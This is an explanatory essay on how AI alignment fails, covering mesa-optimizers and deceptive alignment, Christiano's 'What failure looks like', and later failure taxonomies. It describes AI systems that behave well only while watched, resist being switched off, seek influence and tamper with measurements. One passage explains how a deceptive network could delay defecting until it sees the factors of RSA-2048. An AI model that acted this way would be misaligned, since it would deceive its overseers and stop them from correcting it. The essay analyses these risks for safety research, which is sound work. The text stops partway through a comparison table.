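In suboptimality alignment, the robot does the right thing only because it is making a mistake. Suppose its objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It will be a useful cleaner until it learns that the dirt still exists, so improving its understanding of the world would make its behaviour worse.

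The authors didn't regard the list as complete. Hubinger later said on the AXRP podcast that he thought proxy alignment alone covered more than half of the possibilities and that the other two were mostly edge cases.

Proxies are therefore central to the search problem as well. Even if its trainers had a perfect measure of cleanliness, the robot could still learn to maximize a proxy, the amount of dust in the vacuum cleaner.

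### Why the network might learn something else

A training environment usually fits many objectives, only a few of which agree with the base objective everywhere. "Risks from Learned Optimization" called this problem unidentifiability. Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty when he calculated how many concepts fit a set of photographs. The paper also described a less obvious version. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, so the data contain the right answer. But training selects networks by their behavior, and a network that wants to press the button behaves the same as one that wants the lamp on.

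A proxy may also be simpler than the objective it stands in for. There are many more pseudo-aligned objectives than robustly aligned ones, so the simplest objective that works in training is likely to be pseudo-aligned. For example, early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a human who cared about spreading it would have needed an inborn idea of what it was.

Proxies can also save time, as Hubinger's example of the baby with a stubbed toe shows. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore calls the time penalty meant to discourage mesa-optimizers a double-edged sword. The penalty makes a learned search less likely to arise, but if one does, its objective is more likely to be a proxy.

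The order in which a network learns things might also matter. To pursue proxies, a network has to understand how its actions affect them. To pursue the base objective, it may also have to understand how the proxies affect that objective, which is useless until it knows how its actions affect the proxies. Because gradient descent builds up a network gradually, "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts that networks will become competent at pursuing proxies first and robustly aligned later, if at all.

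On AXRP, Filan asked whether richer training data would solve the problem, since fewer objectives fit a larger and more varied data set. Hubinger answered that trainers often stop well before the network fits all the data. The bias toward simplicity can then outweigh some of the evidence, and the network may learn a simple proxy that the full data set rules out.

Trainers can also deliberately look for situations in which a proxy and the base objective call for different actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that this would become exponentially harder as the base objective grew more complicated. If the objective takes *n* bits to describe, there are 2^*n* − 1 shorter descriptions, which is about a million for 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100. But this probably overstates the difficulty, because a single situation can rule out many candidate proxies at once. If each situation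 ruled out half of those remaining, about 20 situations would be enough for a million candidates, and about 100 for 10³⁰. The difficulty would be in finding situations that divide the candidates so evenly.

### Deceptive alignment

None of these situations would help if the network recognised them as training and behaved well on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "deceptive alignment" for a mesa-optimizer that has a different objective but pursues the base objective to avoid being modified.

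"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with an agent on a 3-by-3 grid. The base objective is to reach the top left corner, A, in as few steps as possible, but the agent wants to reach the top right corner, B, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the first two are training. If the agent goes to B during training, its objective is replaced and it goes to A in every later run. An agent that goes to B in the first run therefore reaches it only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs can go to B in the remaining three.

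For deceptive alignment to occur, they proposed that three conditions must hold:

1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends beyond the next update to its parameters, so that it has something to lose by being changed.
2. It knows that something is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training will stop or because it can do something to escape.

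The second condition may be the easiest to meet. A program that predicts technology companies' share prices might need data about current AI, and could learn from that data how people train systems like itself. The third condition depends only on what the network expects, so a network that wrongly expected to escape soon would also meet it.

Filan found the first condition the hardest to believe, because gradient descent adjusts a network using the score from the current run, and nothing that happens after the update has affected that score. Hubinger replied on AXRP that training could produce a network that cares about later runs without aiming to. Suppose a network has learned to collect red things and then discovers that there are more red things in later runs. To ignore those, it would have to distinguish red things that count from red things that don't, and training gave it no reason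 to do so. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and said that preventing objectives of this kind was one of the best opportunities to intervene. He also pointed out that some methods reward long-term effects directly, such as population-based training, in which trainers run many versions of a model and keep those that do best over many runs.

Once a network is deceptive, training may no longer correct its objective. A network that openly pursues a proxy scores worse when the proxy diverges from the base objective, and training then pushes the proxy to change. A fully deceptive network does whatever the base objective requires, so its own objective hardly affects its score and tends to stay as it is.

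But "Risks from Learned Optimization" does not treat deception as inevitable. A deceptive network has to keep looking for a chance to defect, which takes computation that an honest one could spend on the task. The extra computation might be small on a difficult task, but the paper leaves the amount uncertain. It also suggests that the outcome could depend on whether training corrects the network's objective before the network understands enough to hide it.

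In the interview, Hubinger compared the possible outcomes to three people whom God might choose for following the Bible. In this analogy, Jesus Christ already has the same aims as God. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal cares about something else but follows the Bible because God is choosing people on that basis. There is only one way to be Christ and there are few ways to be Luther, but Pascal could have almost any objective. So Hubinger concluded that, as a naive first guess, we should expect deception.

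This argument relies on the number of possible objectives, but gradient descent doesn't pick one at random. The number of possible Pascals would matter little if training rarely reached any of them, and Hubinger agreed that it also matters how simple each type is and how easily gradient descent would find it. He was less confident in the paper's claims about deception than in its claims that models would learn to search and would pursue simple proxies. Still, he guessed that most of the existential risk from AI came from inner alignment failures, and mostly from deceptive ones, because people would see nothing wrong until it was too late to correct them.

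Trainers could try to stop a network from telling training and deployment apart. Suppose the agent on the grid doesn't know which run it is in, and goes to B with probability *p* each time. It can then expect to reach B

1 + 2(1 − p)² − 3(1 − p)³

times. This is greatest when *p* is 5/9, or about 0.56, and comes to about 1.13 visits. (The authors give a figure of about 0.61 for *p*.) So the agent still does best by gambling, and they concluded that hiding the end of training would not remove the incentive to deceive. But an agent that gambles at these odds has an 80 percent chance of going to B at least once during training. In this example, hiding the end of training would expose most deceptive agents, which is more encouraging than the authors' discussion suggests.

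The end of training might be very hard to hide from a network, however. The network might detect that it had moved from a simulation to the real world, or that it had been running for longer than before. It could also wait for something its trainers can't fake. For example, a deceptive network could behave well until it saw the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had managed to factor. It could check the factors with one multiplication, but trainers who wanted to test its reaction would have to find them first.

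The authors saw deceptive alignment as an instance of adversarial Goodhart, in which the mesa-optimizer exploits its trainers' reliance on good behaviour in training.

### Does it have to search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal workings, so behaviour alone can't make a system one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched through possible designs for one that would. That person was optimizing, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything itself.

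Filan tried the definition on harder cases. In one, a program has a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path through a maze, and a function called "my_maximizer", which mistakenly finds the smallest value instead of the largest. The labels suggest that the program looks for the longest path, but it takes the shortest. Hubinger replied on AXRP that the program's real objective was the opposite of the labelled one. He thought the example showed how badly people could be misled if they could read the labels inside a network but not see what the parts did.

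A lookup table is a harder case for the definition, because it stores the right action for every situation and never searches. Filan pointed out that such a table could copy everything a dangerous mesa-optimizer does and would presumably be just as dangerous. Hubinger didn't think training would ever produce one. For the 10 by 10 mazes discussed earlier, the table would need about 10³⁰ entries, which is a good reason not to worry about lookup tables. But Filan's example still implies that searching isn't what makes a system dangerous. The authors were interested in search because they thought it was the most likely way for training to produce dangerous behaviour.

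Some readers objected that humans may not count as mesa-optimizers either, because presumably no part of the brain stores a single objective for the rest to maximise. Hubinger thought that people do plan some of the time and choose many of their habits by planning. He called them mesa-optimizers "of a form", though not a central example.

Abram Demski made a more general objection in *Selection vs Control*. He distinguished selection, which means looking through a set of options and picking a good one, from control, which means steering the world towards some state, as a thermostat does with temperature. The 2019 paper's definition of optimization covers only selection. Demski agreed that nobody worries about the inner alignment of bottle caps, but he thought selection and control were both meaningful kinds of optimization and didn't want to reserve the word for one of them. A controller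 doesn't need to represent its goal explicitly, so an observer may have to infer what it is steering towards.

A thermostat is harmless, but a much more capable controller might not be. One reader mentioned a small network trained on a game where the player opens chests with keys. The network was too simple to run an explicit search, but it learned to go to the nearest key. If the reward is for opening chests, a player that keeps collecting keys after it has enough is pursuing the wrong thing. Because the network doesn't run an explicit search, it has no mesa-objective by the 2019 definition and so can't be inner misaligned. By the perfect-criterion test, it still has a problem with search, because it could pursue the wrong thing even if a reward for opening chests were exactly what the designers wanted.

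*Risks from Learned Optimization* had anticipated part of this. It assumed that a network that searches would have a coherent objective, but acknowledged in a footnote that it was unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient" for having one. In 2021, Hubinger still defended defining an optimizer as a system that searches. He argued that estimating how likely training is to produce an optimizer requires knowing what one looks like inside, because gradient descent's preference for simple networks concerns their internal structure. Two networks can behave identically in training, one by searching and the other by applying learned heuristics, and then behave very differently in a new situation.

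This is a good argument for studying search, but it doesn't show that only systems that search can have the problem. Hubinger conceded this on AXRP, saying that the definition didn't necessarily cover every model he and his co-authors were concerned about. He also said their analysis was limited by its assumption of a really coherent search with a really coherent objective. Mikulik moved further from the original emphasis. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommended reading the 2019 work alongside a follow-up post he had written more than a year earlier, partly because the post "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation".

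## Christiano's two failure stories of March 2019

*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano 2019) appeared on LessWrong on 17 March 2019, about eleven weeks before the first posts on learned optimization. In it Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described what he expected to happen if people failed to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. He thought the catastrophe would probably be more gradual than people usually pictured, and would happen in a world that already used AI almost everywhere. In the usual picture, a malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

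In Part I of Christiano's story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and they slowly lose control over everything else. In Part II, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually stop cooperating. He called the first ending a whimper and the second a bang, and added that none of the concerns was new.

### Persuading Bob

Suppose someone wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's reactions and search for whatever will win him over. Both methods work for any goal that people can measure easily and soon.

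Now suppose an adviser wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error won't work here, because no quick result will show whether the advice was good. The adviser has to understand why the advice would lead to a good outcome. Christiano's first claim in *What failure looks like* is that machine learning widens the gap between tasks that can be solved by trial and error and tasks like this one, because it can try vastly more strategies than a person could.

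Christiano gives law enforcement as an example. A city wants its residents to be safe, but it can easily measure only how many of them complain and how safe they say they feel. A system that improves those numbers may at first do so by improving policing. Eventually, Christiano thought, it would hide police failures, suppress complaints, create a false sense of security, and coerce and manipulate citizens.

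Human institutions already do a milder version of this. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' pay and promotion. According to a podcast that Clarke relied on, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. If every crime had been recorded before, the records would now be missing two thirds of them. Still, crime did fall, and people found out about the distortion.

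In Part I, people also notice the problem, at least for a while. They improve the measures and forbid the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, this work becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand it to machines that they also select by trial and error. The city now has one system to reduce complaints and another to check the first, and it judges the checker by something easy to measure too. In the end, according to *What failure looks like*, millions of optimizers with simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

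There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for some time, and the machines are also good at making things look prosperous. A country that slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

This is a problem with proxies by the perfect-criterion test. If the police system scored well only when residents were safer, it would gain nothing by suppressing their complaints. Part I adds to the boat race example by explaining why people might not simply change the score.

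Some readers doubted that AI had much to do with the failure described in Part I. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Zvi asked whether it was a future catastrophe or a description of current events. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and thought a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals as well. Christiano agreed that nothing about AI in general made it better at measurable goals. He was talking about machine learning as it was then practised, which mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked. He thought that getting past this limit would in some sense require solving alignment. Part I is therefore a forecast about a particular technology, and anyone who expects training methods to change has good reason to discount it.

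### Policies that seek influence

Part II begins with how training tries out and refines an enormous number of policies, or learned ways of behaving. Christiano expected some of them to eventually understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve particular goals. At that point, a policy whose main goal was influence would also score well, because a good score would lead people to keep and use it.

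One reader thought this was circular, because training rewards the score and not influence. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano answered with the example of a policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. The policy reasons that a good score now will help it get paperclips later, so it scores well, and gradient descent selects it without having to reward influence itself.

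He didn't know how often training would produce such policies, and gave reasons on both sides. Many goals would give a policy a reason to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target. On the other hand, training gradually modifies policies that already do well, so it may arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is clever enough to profit from scheming.

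Christiano thought that this second consideration might only delay the problem. A policy might handle only 97 percent of its training cases correctly because its version of the goal is slightly off. Training could raise that to 98 percent by correcting the goal, or by making the policy seek influence a little more, since it would then work out what its trainers reward. Both changes improve the score equally, so training on the score would not favor the first. Overall, Christiano found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if designers tried hard to prevent it.

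Jan Kulveit, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, was a little more hopeful. He suggested that influence-seeking may take more computation than straightforwardly doing the job, in which case designers could discourage it by penalising computation. This is close to the idea behind Christiano's question about minimal circuits, and in both cases nobody has shown that the saving would be large enough to matter.

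Influence-seeking policies are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano called attempts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems" and argued that they work only while the suppressor can out-think what it is suppressing. If the machines become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the immune system, and the automated part may start seeking influence too.

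*What failure looks like* applies this argument beyond gradient descent. Christiano thought the same thing could happen if engineers kept tweaking an automated company until it made more money. His examples of influence-seeking patterns include living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

### One shock, many failures

Early on, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people will consult them more. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated corporation disappears with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned. If people are good at dealing with these small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one as a warning.

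Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. *What failure looks like* places the catastrophe in a period when society is especially vulnerable, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which pushes more systems into circumstances unlike those they were trained in.

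Systems can all break away at once without coordinating. Suppose that each system has 10 units of influence for as long as it cooperates. If it breaks away, it ends up with 0 if people recover and 20 if they can't. It then does better by breaking away only when the chance of recovery is below 50 percent. In normal times that chance might be 90 percent, so every system cooperates. If a war reduces it to 40 percent, every system in this position does better by breaking away.

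Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned in the comments on *What failure looks like* whether the most powerful systems would join in. He argued that they have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so have reason to police the others. The example above partly supports him, since a system whose influence is already worth 18 would break away only if the chance of recovery fell below 10 percent. Ngo compared the situation to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which might be impossible to recover from but isn't likely. Wei Dai replied with the example of the Chinese Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. He also thought the systems might expect that if they waited, humans would take their influence away.

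Ngo still thought a lot depended on how powerful the systems were. Systems about as powerful as companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe if others opposed them, but systems about as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily. He later went back to the post for concrete examples of influence-seeking and found it too vague. It didn't specify whether AI would have to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, or how well the systems would have to cooperate, so he lowered his confidence in the scenario. This seems fair, because although Christiano was right that any precise vision of catastrophe would be very unlikely, the lack of detail leaves readers with little to check.

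He also allowed for a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

### Old ideas in a new setting

Part I keeps the wrong target from the earlier stories about smiles and paperclips, but drops the single machine that suddenly maximises it. Instead, many systems pursue different measures, and the damage builds up through ordinary business. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke, doubted that this would change the ending. He expected most easily measured goals to lead to edge instantiation if machines pursued them hard enough. He imagined superintelligent stock traders trying to fill the universe with molecule-sized stock markets, competing with weather forecasters trying to freeze the Earth solid to make it perfectly predictable.

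Part II draws on a different idea. Its introduction describes it as "an instance of optimization daemons", though Christiano may have added those words later. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, John Maxwell brought up the boat that circled in a lagoon. If performing well is the best way to gain influence, he asked, why didn't the boat finish its races properly, to fool its operators into leaving the simulation on so that it could keep collecting points? Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, not about systems that receive a goal and discover that influence would help them achieve it. Maxwell said this sounded like a new framing of the daemon idea, and Dai suggested saying so in the post.

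Yudkowsky's daemon emerged from a part of an AI and took it over, and Christiano's earlier one lived in a simulated universe. In his new framing, influence-seekers come out of ordinary commercial training, and people deploy them by the thousand because they work. They behave much as a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer would, but the argument doesn't require them to run an explicit search, so the objection that the 2019 definition of an optimizer was too narrow doesn't apply to them.

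Part II is a problem with search by the perfect-criterion test, since an influence-seeker would score well on a perfect criterion too. Christiano drew the boundary less sharply, writing in *What failure looks like* that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. For example, the law enforcement system might resist being decommissioned because a system that nobody can switch off can keep complaints at zero, or because keeping complaints low was never its goal. The two cases would look the same from the outside, but the test still distinguishes them in principle, because a better measure of safety would remove the first reason to resist and leave the second.

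### Where were the robot armies?

Carl Shulman, who had also written about the risks of AI, complained in the comments on *What failure looks like* that its wording hid the role of force and led readers to think that no robot armies seize control of the world in these scenarios. As evidence, he quoted a Vox article by Dylan Matthews. Matthews had written that the first scenario involves human irrelevance and not quite extinction. He had also taken "influence" to mean influence over other people, as when a startup wins over investors, so he described the danger as extremely persuasive machines. This made Part II sound like a continuation of Part I.

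Shulman explained that the argument was closer to natural selection. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to do so, and they will come into conflict with humans whenever they can gain by it. Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and thought his word "influence" was partly to blame, since he had meant control of the military to be a central example of it. He conceded that phrases like "lots of obvious destruction" were an understatement, and that Part II was more like *Terminator*. But he didn't want to emphasise the army, because he thought failure would probably come before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, and talking about armies might suggest that unity was a solution.

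Christiano conceded less about Part I. He thought that people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for instance by training them to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. When things went wrong, those videos would still look fine. In his view, the danger that an AI would kill everyone came only from failures of inner alignment, or daemons. Shulman objected that Christiano had described how a system trained this way could tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of corrupting a camera involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so this defence would fail only quite late.

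Christiano did admit that Part I was misleading in another way. It described the period when people could still have done something, which might seem very short to an onlooker. A violent takeover could follow perhaps a year later. He thought the most misleading sentence was the last one in Part I, where humanity spreads through the stars and human values are one force among many.

A later critic misread Part I differently, as a story about narrow AI tools that companies adopt under competitive pressure. He found this hard to believe, because a police system that could suppress surveys for years and overcome objections would have to plan about as flexibly as a person. In that case, its designers could presumably teach it goals less crude than complaint numbers, and if it learned the wrong goals and resisted correction, the story would be the familiar one about misaligned agents. Christiano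 replied that he had never meant the systems to be narrow. He said they would understand perfectly well what they were doing, and that the trial and error was in how people chose them. He was also unsure whether they would pursue the measured objective or unrelated values that arose in training, and thought it didn't matter much. The critic then added a note saying he no longer fully endorsed that part of his essay.

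Their disagreement continued because it had never depended entirely on the misreading. The critic thought a system trained on many short tasks would most naturally learn to follow instructions. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly; either behavior would look good for as long as anyone was checking.

### Can Part I become permanent without Part II?

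Part I would not be an existential catastrophe if bad measures made the world worse for only a few decades and people then corrected them. Clarke noticed that the original post contained little about what would stop people from correcting them, and he proposed five mechanisms that might. He found precedents for each.

| Mechanism | Why people don't correct course | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
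| Collective action | Anyone who gives up the systems loses to rivals who keep them | Māori tribes that didn't trade land for guns suffered badly in the Musket Wars |
| Regulatory capture | Those who profit from the systems block new rules | Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The measures all look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Scientists did not reach a consensus on human-caused climate change until the 1990s |
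| Dependency | People have lost the skills to manage without the systems | Farming communities grew too large to go back to hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The systems resist | The British in New Zealand turned to confiscation and war once they had established themselves |

The first three explain delay better than permanence, as Clarke recognised. Climate change has done lasting damage, but the damage lasts because of physics, not because of these three. Clarke relied on dependency and opposition to explain why the loss would be permanent, and Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for a newsletter, also thought these two mattered most.

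Farming is the best precedent for a change that became permanent though no opponent imposed it. Clarke cites evidence, some of it disputed, that farming made human life worse for thousands of years, and nobody could easily go back. But farmers were still people making their own decisions. In New Zealand, Māori lost control of their future to settlers. Clarke considers this a fairly close analogy to Part I, but it looks at least as much like Part II, because the settlers had their own aims from the start. While the settlers were weak, they were useful trading partners, and around 540 chiefs signed a treaty with them. The settlers changed their behaviour when they no longer needed to be welcome.

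There is a reasonable case that Part I can't become permanent by itself. Shah expected people to solve it by default, because they could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Shulman thought the intermediate stage was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano later moved some way towards this view. A commenter on *What failure looks like* quotes him as saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

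However, a bad measure can give a system a motive to seek power. If someone switches off the police system, complaints will go up, so a system whose only goal is to minimise complaints has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Clarke pointed out that this depends on how far ahead the system plans. If its only goal is to minimise complaints by the end of the day, it might offer people better protection if they don't file any, but it has no reason to start a long campaign to change public opinion.

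Christiano explained this most fully when Filan interviewed him on AXRP in 2021. He imagined employees who care only about their performance reviews but can still do a great deal of good work. If one of them fakes a week's figures and the employer finds out the week after, the employer starts judging work by the month, and the faking stops. Lengthening the period fixes every problem seen so far, so sensible people would keep doing it, but the problems that remain take longer to show up than any before them. If nearly all the workers are machines that care only about their reviews, including those that check on the others, the only way left to cheat is to deceive people irreversibly or take control of the reviews, so that the bad review never arrives.

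He gave Filan a second example, in which a system that runs a warehouse tampers with the data on delivery times. People catch it and record the episode as bad. From that record, the system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to tamper only when it can make sure nobody can ever record the episode as bad. Both lessons fit the data, so a problem that began with a faulty measure ends with two possible lessons that can't be distinguished by score.

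In the same interview Christiano described two ways for a system to acquire bad motives. It might want the reward signal used in training, or it might have some arbitrary goal that leads it to want training to favour systems like itself. These correspond roughly to his two parts, and he told Filan that they lead to "basically the same place". He now called the second "radically more speculative" than the first, although in 2019 he had thought influence-seeking very plausible by default. His later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gave the two routes their more usual names, reward hacking and deceptive alignment. Either could end in AI systems disempowering humanity. A system that has been flattering its users or falsifying logs to raise its reward may find that the surest way to keep the reward high is to prevent humans from changing it.

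Whether Part I alone can end in permanent loss of control therefore depends on what counts as coming from Part II. That outcome probably requires systems that act to keep people from correcting them. But the systems don't need a secret goal unrelated to what their designers measured, because pursuing the measure strongly enough could give them the same reason to resist. A better measure might then prevent the catastrophe in Part I, if people found it before the systems could stop them from using it.

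## Other ways of dividing the problem, 2016 to 2022

Carlsmith's two headings were one of several ways to sort what can go wrong with a trained system. Between 2016 and 2022, other researchers divided the problems differently, usually because they wanted categories that would help them choose experiments or research projects.

### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that talk of superintelligent agents with bad objectives could become needlessly speculative. They wanted to collect problems that people could experiment on straight away. Paul Christiano was one of the authors. They sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong:

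- The designer chose the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".
- The designer knows the right objective, or can at least check particular cases against it, but checking costs too much to do often. The system then extrapolates badly from the few cases that people checked.
- The objective is right, and a system with perfect beliefs would behave correctly, but the training data are too few or badly chosen, or the model can't represent what it needs to.

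"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its running example. If the robot's reward depends on not seeing any mess, it might switch off its own vision. It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The reliable way to tell what to keep is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but the robot can't ask about every object. It might also try pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, or apply habits it learned in the office to a factory floor.

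In Carlsmith's terms, a wrong objective is a problem with proxies, but an objective that is hard to evaluate often can lead to a problem with either proxies or search. Suppose the designers get correct feedback on 50 objects, none of them a phone, and the robot learns to throw away everything small, including phones. A perfect criterion would not have prevented this mistake, so it is a problem with search. If the designers instead fill the gaps between evaluations with an easily checked rule, such as rewarding a bare floor, mistakes caused by that rule are a problem with proxies.

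The last category covers failures under a correct objective, which Amodei and colleagues pictured as mistakes, such as when the robot with the wet mop doesn't know enough about electricity. But a program that pursues the green arrow in the maze could know where the exit is and still walk past it. Perfect knowledge would help only if it included what earned reward in training and the program cared about earning that reward.

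### The score the agent can't see

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) turned eight safety problems into games on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. Each game has two scores. The agent receives the reward *R* but never sees the second score, *R*\*, which measures what the designers want. The game poses a "robustness" problem if the two scores are identical and a "specification" problem if they differ.

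In one of the specification games, an agent has to cross a warehouse. It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. It must enter a square where it has a 50 percent chance of being stuck until the episode ends, which represents people switching it off. It can take a longer route past a button that disables this off-switch. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the longer one 14, the direct route earns 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30, while the longer route always earns 36. The agent therefore earns more on average by disabling the off-switch, although the designers want it to be indifferent to the switch.

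This division is very close to the perfect-criterion test, because a perfect criterion is one where *R* and *R*\* agree. But robustness covers more than problems with search. It includes every failure that remains once the reward is right, such as when an agent damages itself while exploring or an opponent fools it.

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others at DeepMind added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness in 2018. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, later adopted the same three categories in an introductory brief. The brief defines specification as making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness as keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as whether human operators can analyse and understand it. Assurance doesn't describe a cause of failure, since a system that is impossible to inspect can still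 work well.

Interruptibility, the subject of the warehouse game, also moved from specification in 2017 to assurance in 2018. Specification now covered the whole gap between what designers intend and what a system does, so it included the creation of dangerous subagents. By the 2017 definition, a subagent that arose under a correct reward would have been a robustness problem.

These categories were mainly for organising research, and DeepMind used them that way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) bases its research plan on the assumption that a system can learn what its users intend accurately enough. In terms of these categories, the plan assumes that learning can avoid specification problems.

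### Outer alignment with infinite data

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" soon became a checklist. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on both, and also on whether it could compete with less safe methods in training and in performance. By November 2020 he had seen so much confusion about the two terms that he published new definitions. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, placed them in a larger scheme:

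- A system is **impact aligned** if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad.
- It is **intent aligned** if the best possible policy for the objective it appears to pursue would be impact aligned.
- A training objective is **outer aligned** if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- A system has **objective robustness** if the best policy for the objective it appears to pursue is aligned with the training objective. Inner alignment is the same requirement for the internal objective of a mesa-optimizer.
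- It has **capability robustness** if it goes on pursuing its apparent objective well in new situations.

Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, the program from 2019 that pursued doors, as its trainers wanted, was intent aligned by luck and without outer alignment, since they had mistakenly rewarded red things.

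The new definition of outer alignment uses almost the same idealisation as Amodei and colleagues' definition of a wrong objective, and readers questioned it. A model that has memorised the right answer to every training example scores perfectly, but it could do anything on other inputs. So if "infinite data" meant training data, no objective could be outer aligned. Hubinger replied in the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* that he meant every input the model is given, including after deployment. This avoids the problem, but it requires a score for situations the trainers may never have considered. He accepted that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then "starts breaking down as a concept".

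Another reader gave the example of an AI researcher who means well and is competent by ordinary standards, but unknowingly builds an AI that causes a catastrophe. Hubinger's scheme implies that this researcher lacks either intent alignment or capability robustness, and neither description fits well. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter raised a different doubt. Its author expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and larger models, without a clear divide between failures of objective and failures of capability.

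### Bad feedback or bad generalisation

By 2022, researchers were calling failures of objective robustness "goal misgeneralization" and contrasting them with specification gaming, the term Krakovna and colleagues had used for cases like the boat race. Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind counted a failure as specification gaming if the system received bad feedback on its training data. Good feedback, by their definition, rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. In goal misgeneralization, the system meets unfamiliar situations and competently pursues something its designers didn't intend, though a single scenario can involve both kinds of failure.

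They acknowledged that their definition has an awkward consequence. A single piece of bad feedback makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if the feedback made no difference. If raters judge 10,000 answers, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong, the chance that they make no mistakes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Read literally, the definition would make nearly every failure of a system trained on human ratings count as specification gaming.

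Kenton et al.'s *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) sorts ten published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. It groups them by which of the two causes they involve, and by whether the path to catastrophe is a system that seeks power or the interaction of many systems. Five of the ten involve both causes and a power-seeking system, including Carlsmith's report and Part II of Christiano's story.

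The review was meant to help its authors choose research projects, and some of its classifications are debatable. Michael Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward comes from a thermometer. At first, the agent can't tell whether it is being rewarded for the temperature of the room or for the number on the thermometer. It experiments, discovers that the number determines its reward, and tampers with the thermometer. The review classifies this only as specification gaming, which is right if the agent gets high rewards for tampering during training. But until the agent experiments, the room's temperature and the thermometer's number explain its rewards equally well, as the arrow and the exit do in the maze. The review also criticises the account for assuming without argument that the agent would aim to maximise reward, when it might have learned some other motivation.

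*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a document from an internship at EffiSciences, described the review's technical causes as inadequate and said some of the accounts needed finer distinctions. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, Richard Ngo arranged similar categories as successive phases. He expected misspecified rewards to be the main concern first, then deceptive alignment, and then goal misgeneralization, with no sharp boundaries between them.

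### Four cases compared

The divisions are easiest to compare on particular cases. In the last case in the table, trainers see everything a model does in training and score it correctly. The model has a different goal from the one they intended, but it behaves well because they are watching and stops behaving well after release.

| Case | Proxies or search | Source of accident | DeepMind, 2017–18 | Outer or inner alignment | Gaming or misgeneralization | Path to catastrophe |
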